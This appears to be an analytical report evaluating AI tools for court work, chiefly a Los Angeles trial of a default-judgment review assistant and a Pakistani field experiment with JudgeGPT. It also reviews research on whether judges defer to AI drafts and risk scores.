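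The last of them is the relative error reduction, the share of mistakes that disappeared. For example, to check the last payment date, a reviewer has to find it in the complaint, look for evidence of it in the sworn records, and compare it with the date of the lawsuit. Students without AI got this right in 78% of 204 reviews and made 45 mistakes. Students with AI got it right in 88% and made 24 mistakes, which is 21 fewer, a 47% reduction.

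| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Fewer mistakes | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

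The reduction in mistakes is statistically significant only for the last payment date, the charge-off balance and the address. Chance could explain the other reductions, such as the 60% drop for agreement to the debt, which was a fall from ten mistakes to four.

Pew Charitable Trusts write that AI-supported review "can reduce errors by 53% and time spent by 33%", but quoting only the best results makes the tool look better than it is. These were the highest statistically significant reductions for any single requirement in an earlier draft of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The 53% was for the charge-off balance and the 33% for the last payment date. The average time saving in both versions was 25.9%.

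Students without AI spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, and students with AI spent about 37. Over seven requirements, this saves about a minute and a half per case. The savings were largest where students had to search several pages for one fact. They were smallest for agreement to the debt, where students only had to look in one place, and for the chain of title, which takes more reasoning. Worledge and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when checking an answer is faster than finding it.

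They also suggest that theirs may be the first study to show significant gains in both speed and accuracy when people work with AI on a legal task. That is doubtful, because an earlier randomised trial with law students, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, found that two AI tools significantly improved the quality of legal work and appeared to keep the gains in speed.

### Mostly fewer false alarms

A false alarm, in which the reviewer marks valid paperwork as defective, delays the creditor and makes the court look at the case again. A missed defect can leave a debtor with a judgment that the law does not allow. The accuracy figures give both mistakes equal weight, but readers can use the rates that Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement to calculate the numbers of false alarms and missed defects separately.

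| Requirement | Defects present | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
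| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students with AI made 76 fewer mistakes in total (91 instead of 167). They raised 68 fewer false alarms but missed only eight fewer defects. Six of those eight involved a single requirement, that the request match the complaint.

Most files are in order, so a reviewer who marked everything "Satisfied" would have made only 89 mistakes, two fewer than the students with AI, but would have caught no defects. Average accuracy therefore cannot distinguish careful review from no review. The share of defects caught is a better measure of what debtors gain, and it rose from 75% to 84% with AI.

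Even this increase is uncertain, because the 89 defects come from a smaller number of files, some of which several students reviewed. For the most serious defects, which should block a judgment entirely, students caught eight of 11 without AI and nine of 11 with it. The improvement was greater for defects that should reduce the sum awarded, where students caught 11 of 18 without AI and 17 of 18 with it. If the trial can show any benefit for debtors, it is that fewer of them would have to pay more than the complaint asked for.

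When a reviewer raises fewer false alarms, creditors with valid claims also benefit, and so does the court, which has to look at every returned case again. This benefit differs from protecting people who never came to court.

### Over-reliance and bad addresses

Worledge and colleagues also measured over-reliance by counting how often a student with AI accepted a wrong recommendation when a student without AI had answered correctly. This happened in a few cases for each requirement. Students with AI rejected most of the wrong recommendations, and they gained more from accepting correct ones than they lost from accepting wrong ones.

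No student reviewed the same case both with and without AI, so the measure compares two different people, and one may have been more careful. The trial also had no group that received recommendations without citations, so it cannot show whether the citations reduced over-reliance, or whether a bare "Satisfied" would have worked as well.

Bad addresses were the only type of defect that students caught less often with AI (12 of 19, compared with 13 without it). In the earlier draft, which used a slightly larger set of cases, they caught 16 of 24 with AI and 18 without. Students with AI also caught one fewer wrong charge-off balance in that draft, but one more in the final version. Differences of one or two cases are too small to tell whether AI helps or hurts.

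The question deserves a larger test, because an address problem can be a sign that the court papers went to the wrong place or that the creditor is suing the wrong person. But even a reviewer who caught every mismatch in the file would miss that a debtor like Anna Nowak had moved since the lender last updated its records.

On their own, the AI's recommendations were right about 92.7% of the time in the trial. The students who reviewed them were about one percentage point more accurate, a difference that is not statistically significant. On whether the request matched the complaint, the AI alone was more accurate (93%) than the students who used it (91%), so students overrode correct recommendations more often than they fixed wrong ones. Because human review added little accuracy in this trial, the argument for keeping it has to rest partly on other grounds, such as having a person who is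 accountable for the result.

### A fairness test that changed only the names

To test for bias, the researchers replaced the defendants' names throughout the files with names that suggest a particular race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) and gender. They ran each of 155 cases through the Default Assistant eight times with different names and compared its accuracy across the groups. The largest difference, 0.76 percentage points, was between names that suggest women and names that suggest men. A statistical test ruled out differences of more than two points for every pair of groups, which is stronger evidence against bias than failing to find a difference.

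This is reassuring about names, and the task leaves less room for bias than one that calls for an opinion. But a file also contains addresses and spending records, which can indicate a person's race or income, and the researchers did not vary those. They tested the software alone, not the students using it. They also compared overall accuracy, so the test could miss a bias that caused more missed defects for one group and more false alarms for another.

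### From law students to court staff

Results from students do not always apply to professionals. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment with 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on which party was more sympathetic and not on the law, while the students' decisions depended on the law and not on sympathy. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only results from highly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, are likely to apply to real courts.

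The objection is weaker here than it would be for a study of rulings. Spamann and Klöhn limit their conclusion to legal reasoning, and finding a date in a bank record requires little legal reasoning. Research attorneys would use the Default Assistant, and the court is considering giving the work to clerks, who are often recent law graduates.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an older trial of GPT-4 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that where AI improved quality, the least skilled students gained the most. Attorneys who have reviewed hundreds of files may therefore gain less than students reviewing their first, but may also be better at spotting a wrong recommendation.

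#### More time and a checklist

The students had 10 minutes per case, two and a half times what the court's attorneys have, and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not provide. Worledge and colleagues consider the trial conservative because the group without AI worked under better conditions than real staff do. The audit supports this view, since students without AI caught eight of 11 defects that should have blocked a judgment, while the court had caught none of the six in the audited requests.

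But this comparison also suggests that the court could improve a great deal without AI. The students' checklist and extra time may alone explain most of the difference between them and the court. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two, because both groups had the same checklist and time limit. However, the students who used the checklist without AI raised 145 false alarms, and a court that did the same would return many valid claims to creditors. The Default Assistant nearly halved the number of false alarms.

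It is also unclear whether the tool would save the court any time. Students with AI spent a little over four minutes per case on the seven requirements, about as long as the court's attorneys already take. If attorneys used the tool as carefully as the students did, the court would get a better review in about the same time.

If reviewers used the tool less carefully than the students did, over-reliance could increase. A reviewer with four minutes has less time than a student with 10 to open a citation and compare it with the recommendation. The trial's estimate was therefore conservative for accuracy but not for over-reliance. The trial also lasted only four hours, including the training, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that over weeks or months reviewers might learn to trust the tool too much or too little.

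#### A model about to disappear

The Default Assistant that the students used ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, but the researchers refined their instructions by testing them on GPT-4.1, and the court in Québec found that its agents behaved differently after an update. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before switching. The court could do this cheaply by running the new version on the 168 cases that already have agreed answers. This would measure the software's accuracy, but not how people respond to its new mistakes.

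The legal rules change as well as the model. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter interpretation of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. The researchers designed the tool so that someone can add or change one requirement without rebuilding the rest. Each change still requires new instructions and tests, however, and Worledge and colleagues concede that software makes a court's practices harder to change.

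In the commentary *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, the California judge Schwartz (2026) explains that default review nevertheless suits AI because many of the questions have definite answers, such as whether a document is present, when the defendant was served and whether the sums match. Schwartz also points out that a court-wide tool will repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge will. For example, a tool that misread how one large debt buyer formats its statements could give the same wrong answer in thousands of cases.

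Schwartz proposes a similar tool for creditors' lawyers to use before filing. If it worked, it could remove many of the correctable defects that the audit found in 32% of cases, before court staff had to look for them. It would help less with claims that are too old or lack evidence, since editing the papers cannot supply missing evidence.

#### The test in the court itself

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (August 2026) reported that the team was piloting and evaluating the Default Assistant, with new funding from Stanford Impact Labs, whose grants at this stage last up to three years. A research attorney would check the tool's recommendations before a judge decided, so the judge's view of the case would depend on both the recommendation and the attorney's check.

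The most useful result would be the share of granted judgments that the court should have refused, measured in the same way as in the audit. This will take a much larger sample than 188. To reliably detect a fall from 4% to 2%, the researchers would have to audit more than 1,000 judgments made with the tool and the same number made without it.

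## A field experiment: AI access for 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan

Sitting judges in Pakistan used a chatbot called JudgeGPT in their own work for months, whereas the law students in the Los Angeles trial checked files for a few hours. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report that judges used it much more if they had also taken a course on it, and that districts with more of these judges resolved about 6% more cases. The published figures overstate the certainty of this increase, and the researchers did not test whether the rulings were correct.

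### Fewer than two judges per 100,000 people

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. At the end of 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts, where most civil and criminal cases begin. Trial judges have little help with research or drafting.

Jamali (2025), in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, describes a dispute between two brothers over a property let for 35,000 rupees a month (about $125), which went through four courts in seven years. In its 2025 ruling, Pakistan's Supreme Court recommended AI as a way to shorten such delays, but only as an aid to the judge's own reasoning.

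### How JudgeGPT answers a question

The researchers and the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, built JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software chooses search terms and searches 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes, which the researchers had divided into short passages. It ranks the passages by how well their words match the search terms, then gives the model the question and the ten best matches. Footnotes in the answer link to the sources.

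This research and drafting tool searches published law but not the papers in the case, so the judge has to paste in any facts or documents.

Commercial chatbots often invented Pakistani case law, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. JudgeGPT has built-in instructions to cite only the cases supplied to it, but a model can fail to follow instructions. Mehmood and colleagues don't describe an automatic quotation check like the Default Assistant's, or report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated.

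### Three arms, drawn from two pools

The study compares three arms. In the largest, 1,197 judges received access to JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom about what the tool does well, where it goes wrong and how to check its answers. A second arm of 180 judges received access and a generic course on technology and law. The control arm of 182 judges took the same generic course without access. (The Telkom article mistakenly says that the last group had no training.)

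The researchers assigned judges to these arms in two random draws. According to the trial's public registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up by February 2024, and the first draw determined which of them would start first. Another 580 volunteered later, and a second draw in October 2024 divided them among the three arms.

| Group | Judges | Signed up | Course began | Access | Training |
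|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 487 | Early | March 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| Second wave | 492 | Early | September 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| Third wave | 218 | Late | February 2025 | Yes | Targeted |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Late | February 2025 | Yes | Generic |
| Control | 182 | Late | February 2025 | No | Generic |

Only the third wave comes from the same pool as the two groups with generic training. Before any course, the judges who signed up early reported a heavier workload and more confidence in their legal research than those who signed up late. Comparing all 1,197 judges with those two groups therefore mixes the effect of training with differences between early and late volunteers.

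### Training and use

The press figures on use match the paper. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Average per judge | Targeted training | Generic training |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | 56 (51 to 62) | 10 (6 to 14) |
| Prompts | 212 (185 to 238) | 25 (7 to 44) |

Some of this gap reflects coursework. The targeted course included five assignments that required judges to use AI, while the generic course did not. Use was also heaviest around the courses. Users sent 28,703 prompts in March 2024, when the first course began, and 9,008 in June, when there were about as many accounts.

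Most judges with targeted training also had access for longer than those with generic training. Mehmood and colleagues account for this in a chart that counts from the week each judge received access. By week 40, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with generic training. The gap in logins is about threefold on this measure, compared with nearly sixfold in the averages above.

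Use declined more over time than these averages imply. The number of people logging in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and fell to 234 in May 2026, or 15% of the 1,531 registered accounts. Pakistan's judges may need continuing support, like the weekly support Québec's court gave its volunteers, but the trial did not test that.

In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group, who did not have JudgeGPT, said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. Targeted training with access raised that share by 13 percentage points (range 3 to 23). For the third wave alone, which is the fairest comparison, the increase was 8 points (range −5 to 21). Judges who had access with generic training reported almost the same increase, at 7 points. One reason may be that 71 of the 218 judges in the third wave never received an account because they had not completed a compulsory survey.

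### How the researchers arrived at 6.3%

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district and year, not by judge. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first wave, and compared how the number of resolved cases changed between 2021 and 2024 in districts with higher and lower shares. They did not count the other groups with access as trained, although the second wave had the tool for the last third of 2024.

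A district with the median share of trained judges, 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases in 2024 (range 1,612 to 2,083). This is 6.3% of the average of 29,201 cases resolved per district each year. For a district with 6.7% trained judges, the estimate is 616 more cases. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the gain was credible and likely to grow as judges used the tool more.

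The researchers found that districts with more trained judges had not been on a different trend before 2024. The estimate stayed positive when they left out any one region. When they reassigned the training at random 1,000 times, they rarely got an effect as large as the real one. Judges with targeted training did not report longer hours, so the gain does not seem to come from working more.

There are nevertheless good reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

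- **Impossible shares.** The paper's summary table gives the share of trained judges a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share cannot be greater than 1. The median of 0.20 is plausible, since 487 is about a fifth of all the judges in these districts. If the impossible values went into the main calculation, neither the estimate nor its narrow range is reliable.
- **Too many cases per prompt.** The estimate implies that each trained judge resolved 462 extra cases in 2024, a third more than usual. Judges had sent just over 200 prompts each by week 40, so every prompt would have had to produce about two extra resolved cases.
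- **A national surge.** Resolved cases across the country rose by 50% in 2024, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million. The calculation removes the average change from year to year, but it could still credit JudgeGPT with a surge that happened to be larger in districts with more trained judges.
- **Volunteers.** Chance decided which volunteers went first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district with many keen judges may have been improving for other reasons.

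When Mehmood and colleagues used the number of trained judges instead of the share, the effect was still positive but much less precise, and its range just included zero. Together, the results make some increase likely but leave its size uncertain.

Comparing individual judges would have been stronger. Before the trial, the researchers asked every judge how many cases they had decided in the previous month, but they do not report the same figure for after the trial. Comparing the first wave with the second in the summer of 2024, when only one wave had the tool, would have avoided the problem of volunteers.

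The researchers also did not originally plan to use the number of resolved cases as a main outcome. The May 2024 AEA RCT Registry entry lists it as a secondary outcome, to be studied if the data became available, and a November 2024 update removed it from the study summary. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the court records were not available when they registered the trial.

The district figures also cannot be used to measure the value of training, because both groups with generic training started in 2025, after the court data ends. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* concludes that most of the gains disappear without training, but the trial shows this only for use of the tool, not for resolved cases.

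### Delay and appeals

The researchers had hoped to obtain data on how long cases take, but the paper contains none, so it doesn't show whether AI access reduced delay. A court that resolves more cases should eventually have a shorter queue, unless people file more cases or judges resolve the quick ones first.

At the median share of trained judges, appeals fell by an estimated 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. The range runs from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.02, so the safest reading is that the appeal rate did not change noticeably.

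These are appeals to other judges in the same district courts. The researchers did not yet have data on appeals to the High Courts or on reversals by higher courts, which may take years. Cases resolved late in 2024 also counted as resolved before the losing side had much time to appeal. And a litigant may accept a wrong ruling because an appeal costs more than the sum in dispute, which makes appeals a particularly poor measure of quality in low-value cases.

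### How an AI model graded the judgments

To measure quality, the researchers collected about 4,000 judgments that participating judges wrote before and after their course. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after, without saying which was which. The model compared their clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality, and rated the difference on a five-point scale.

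Two Pakistani lawyers then rated 90 of these pairs on the same scale, also without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with each other on which judgment was better in 73.0% of pairs and with GPT-5-mini in 70.6%. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time.

This check shows that the model's preferences are about as close to a lawyer's as another lawyer's are, but not that the preferred judgment was correct. The lawyers saw only the two texts, so they could not tell whether a judge had left out a key document or believed the wrong witness. The model may also favour text that AI has polished. Mehmood and colleagues report how often the lawyers agreed with the model, but not how often the lawyers preferred the later judgment, which would have been a direct human test.

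| Feature of the later judgments | Control group | Change with access and targeted training | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that GPT-5-mini preferred to earlier ones | 42% | +17 points | -0.3 to +34 points |
| Text that a detector classed as AI-written | 15% | +8.5 points | +0.3 to +17 points |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | -2.9 | -8.9 to +3.1 |

The Telkom article reports that the model preferred the later judgments of trained judges 59% of the time, but leaves out the 42% for the control group. The 17-point difference is based on only 259 of the 1,559 judges and could be due to chance (p = 0.19 in a statistical test suited to such a small comparison group).

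The judges may also have chosen which judgments to hand in. The researchers had planned to randomly sample 50 judgments from before the training and 50 from after it, but instead collected the texts as part of the judges' coursework. A judge who has just taken a course on better drafting might well submit a carefully drafted example.

Mehmood and colleagues also report that the judgments were about as long and as readable as before, and that they contained no fewer legal arguments, measured by the number of references to statutes and precedents. The last finding is doubtful. The estimate is a fall of about 40%, and although its range is wide, the same statistical test suggests that access affected the count (p = 0.04). Fewer references could mean a more concise judgment or a less thorough one.

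John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, told IEEE Spectrum that the project helped judges deal with more cases more quickly, but that it was less clear whether the quality of justice had improved.

### What judges asked the tool to decide

The researchers did not measure whether judges remained independent. They did classify what judges typed into JudgeGPT, which provides some indirect evidence.

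More than half of the requests were for information, such as the meaning of a legal term. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted the tool to write or edit it. Roughly another fifth were what Mehmood and colleagues call "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge asked the tool to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

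If a fifth of users' 135,000 conversations by May 2026 were of this kind, there were about 27,000 of them. Judges still signed every ruling, but the data does not show how often they adopted the tool's answer or whether they had formed a view before asking. The researchers classified only the judges' messages, not the tool's replies, so they cannot tell whether the answers were right.

Targeted training moved judges towards using AI for editing and summarising and away from open legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. According to the Telkom article, the training also reduced inappropriate delegation. Mehmood and colleagues write only that trained judges more often made the decision themselves and asked the tool to carry it out.

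### The return of $38.50 per dollar

The return of $38.50 for each dollar spent appears in the paper, but nobody saved this money. The researchers calculated it for an imaginary court with 10 judges:

1. Each judge normally resolves 115 cases a month, so the court resolves 1,150.
2. With JudgeGPT, each judge resolves 38.5 more, or 153.5 in total.
3. The court could then resolve its 1,150 cases with eight judges instead of 10.
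4. Two salaries of $12,323 come to $24,646 a year. JudgeGPT costs $6.50 a month for each of the eight judges, or $624 a year, which leaves $24,022.
5. Dividing $24,022 by $624 gives 38.5.

The number of extra cases and the dollar figure are both 38.5 by coincidence, but the Telkom article presents them side by side as if one led to the other.

The calculation depends on the uncertain increase of a third in each judge's output. It also counts only the cost of running the software, leaving out the costs of building and maintaining JudgeGPT and of the lectures, even though the researchers believe the results depend on training. When they raised the monthly cost to $20 per judge to allow for some of these expenses, the return fell to $11.80.

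Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not reduce the number of judges or the courts' budgets, and describe the result as the value of the extra capacity. With 2.26 million cases waiting, Pakistan is more likely to use any spare capacity to reduce the backlog than to cut judges.

### How far the result applies to low-value cases

The researchers separate civil from criminal cases, but not small claims from large ones. Resolved cases of both types increased with the number of trained judges, but criminal cases increased more. Converting the paper's estimates into numbers of cases suggests that about 85% of the extra resolved cases were criminal, though the ranges are wide. The national surge in 2024 was also mostly criminal, as resolved criminal cases rose 82% and civil ones 15%. The 6.3% is therefore much weaker evidence about civil disputes over modest sums than it first appears.

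JudgeGPT is most likely to help in contested low-value cases, such as the brothers' rent dispute, where a judge has to find the law and write a reasoned ruling. It has less to offer in undisputed debt claims, which need little legal research and which courts in England already decide by the hundred thousand with hardly any work by a judge. Those claims lack someone to check the papers and the address. If Anna Nowak's claim form goes to her old flat, a tool that searches precedents will not discover the mistake, and a faster court will just enter judgment against her sooner.

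## Do judges defer to an AI draft? Studies of judgment under advice

The Pakistani trial did not settle how far the judges were still deciding for themselves. The main objection to AI drafts is that a judge who reads one first no longer decides freely. Experiments partly support this objection, showing that a single number can shift the damages or sentence a judge chooses. In real bail and sentencing decisions, however, American judges often depart from the computer scores they receive. An AI draft in a small claim differs from both settings, and several of the differences make deference more likely.

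### Who makes the objection

Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County, accepts that AI could save judges time on repetitive motions but calls its use to generate rulings "problematic". He told the Los Angeles Times that a clerk's proposal greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge, who spoke anonymously and had not used the court's drafting software, said that even when a judge does not adopt a draft, "psychologically that has become your reference point". If they are right, a judge required to review and edit a draft does so only after it has influenced them.

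Sir Geoffrey Vos worries more about volume. In August 2026, as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, he gave a lecture titled *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*. Vos (2026) finds it hard to separate decisions that machines make from those they assist, because a judge needs far longer to check an answer than the software needs to produce it. He predicts that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval". He still urges judges to embrace AI, and he expects people to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes because it is cheap.

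Vos's argument does not depend on any bias in the judge. If the 1,000 decisions are default judgments in debt cases, checking them would take 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks, at the four minutes per file that Los Angeles research attorneys now spend. At the 14 minutes that law students needed for a careful audit, it would take more than six weeks. A judge with one week has just over two minutes per file, and even a sceptical judge cannot read 55 pages in that time. But the court chooses how much time to allow, so the outcome is less inevitable than Vos suggests.

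Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in a 2026 speech that the danger of automation bias grows as AI becomes more reliable, until the human in the loop may be little more than a rubber stamp, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия* ("AI claims, AI judge"). He also fears that judges who stop researching and writing will lose the skill they need to notice errors. Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the High Court, expects standardised prompts and summaries to lead eventually to standardised outcomes in courts that still look independent, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*.

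### How a first number moves a judge

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) reports the best-known experiment on this. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including anchoring and hindsight bias, and found that all five had a significant effect. The judges resisted two of the five somewhat better than lay people do, but anchoring was not one of them.

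In the anchoring test, the judges decided how much compensation to award an injured plaintiff. Some of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. According to Buck (2008), a blogger who summarised the results, judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000 on average, while judges who had seen it awarded $882,000, or 29% less. The motion was meritless, and the figure in it was less than a tenth of either group's average award, but it still pulled the awards down. This supports the anonymous judge's point that an answer can influence a judge who rejects it.

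Other experiments used even less relevant numbers. In a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, described in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), experienced legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the result. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they stated them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation when they knew that the law capped it. A plaintiff's mention of an award on a court TV show also affected the judges.

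*The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, the Law Project's secondary list of studies covering 1,090 judges in four countries, reports that prison sentences were 28% to 60% longer after a prosecutor made an absurdly high demand.

These experiments used hypothetical cases, and most concerned amounts that nobody can calculate, such as damages for pain or the length of a prison sentence. The judge has to construct a number and takes hints from any source. Rachlinski and colleagues note that other sums, such as medical bills and lost wages, are fairly easy to work out. The same is true of most debts. Once a judge accepts that Anna Nowak had moved out, the last two months come off her bill, with little room for compromise. Anchoring is more likely in a claim over a badly fitted kitchen, where the judge must estimate how much less the work is worth.

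In a debt claim, automation bias is a greater danger than anchoring, and the anchoring experiments did not test it. The dice and the meritless motion in those experiments also gave judges no useful information, so any movement towards them was a mistake. A draft ruling usually contains some useful information, so a judge may be right to move towards it.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Research on judges and machine advice in real cases comes mainly from American criminal courts. A risk score estimates, from recorded facts such as age and previous convictions, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge sees the score before deciding on bail or a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of such tools in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

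The strongest evidence is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But it did not significantly change how often judges released people who went on to offend, or how often they were too strict with people who did not. The 70% is therefore poor evidence of deference, since judges may often choose the recommended option without advice.

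Virginia gave judges a risk score to keep a quarter of non-violent offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from it, treating young defendants more leniently than the score suggested and Black defendants more harshly. The overall incarceration rate did not fall. The scores' influence also shrank over the years, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

Scores did change decisions in some places. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes Travis County, Texas, which began scoring 75% of defendants in 2013 and then detained fewer people before trial. In Polk County, Iowa, judges with the scores made both more lenient and more severe decisions. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 1.4 million people, found a small overall reduction in detention, but the effect was not statistically significant without the 11 studies that had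 a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the studies they review and think this should calm fears of automation bias. Their review doesn't support that conclusion for AI drafts, because it deliberately excludes tools that generate documents. The studies also cover only a few tools, almost all American, and the search for studies was not exhaustive.

Judges had good reason to distrust these scores. Researchers often rate such tools by how well they separate people who reoffend from people who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another analysis found that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges without it. Judges who overruled it often spared defendants unnecessary cash bail.

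### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

A judge can misuse advice by rejecting a correct answer or by adopting a wrong one, and the rate of agreement does not show how often either happens. Suppose a tool drafts rulings in 100 small claims and gets 92 right. Two judges each adopt 92 of the drafts, but one rejects the 8 wrong drafts, while the other rejects 8 correct drafts and adopts all the wrong ones.

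| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts adopted | 92 | 84 |
| Right drafts replaced with a wrong ruling | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong drafts adopted | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong rulings in total | 0 | 16 |

Judge B would have done better to sign every AI draft unread, which would have produced eight wrong rulings. A court can tell which kind of judge it has only if someone knows the right answers.

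In a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges outperformed the algorithm when they used their discretion, and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. An average effect near zero can therefore result from good and bad overrides that cancel each other out.

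The law students in the Los Angeles trial also made both mistakes, although they rejected most of the tool's wrong recommendations. But the tool gave them recommendations with citations on narrow questions, not a finished ruling.

Other experiments with legal AI also did not test draft rulings. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, AI highlighting saved law students time and AI summaries did not. Students with both aids were faster than students with neither, but slower than those with only highlighting. The researchers compared forms of assistance, not right and wrong answers. They also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries. Highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document and increased their trust in the summaries. The test was too small to show whether people still catch mistakes when they use highlighting.

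A direct test would give judges the same small claims with a correct draft, a wrong draft or no draft. Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Pakistani one did this.

### Why a draft may sway judges more than a score

A risk score leaves almost all the work to the judge, so rejecting it takes about as much effort as following it. A judge can adopt a draft ruling by signing it, but rejecting it means going back to the file and writing a new one. The difference in effort between signing and rewriting grows as drafts become more complete. A judge can sign a draft they find unconvincing because writing a new one would take half an hour.

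A draft also contains many choices that the judge may not notice, such as which facts come first, which dates matter and how to word the issue. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, calls these "micro-judgments". She considers the way AI hides them far more dangerous than hallucinations (Dominguez Braswell 2026, *Invisible Judgments*). For example, describing Nowak's case as "a customer who disputes her final bill" makes the supplier's arithmetic the issue, while describing it as "a tenant billed after she moved out" makes the moving date the issue. Both descriptions are accurate, and checking every quotation would find no error in either.

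The wording of the judge's question can also shape the answer. Schlegel, a judge, writes in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that AI systems give confident answers even when they are wrong, and tend to support whatever position the question implies. A judge who asks for a ruling in the supplier's favour will probably get a persuasive one, and may mistake it for independent confirmation of their first impression.

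These are good reasons to expect a stronger effect, but they are not measurements of one. *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment* (Martin, 2026), a commentary for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, calls an AI draft the most seductive anchor imaginable because it looks like a lawyer's work. This is plausible, but it is still a guess, because the research on anchoring with judges mostly concerns numbers.

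Judges also overrule scores partly because they have information that the software lacks. A bail judge, for example, may notice signs of remorse when seeing the defendant in person. In an uncontested debt claim, the judge has only the creditor's papers, which the tool has already processed, and nobody appears in court to contradict the draft. The judge in a contested small claim can learn more, because Nowak can say in court that she moved out in March.

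Time pressure probably matters too, although bail hearings are often short and judges still overrule the risk scores. Low-value claims may be unusual in combining a short time limit with a finished text and no one arguing the other side.

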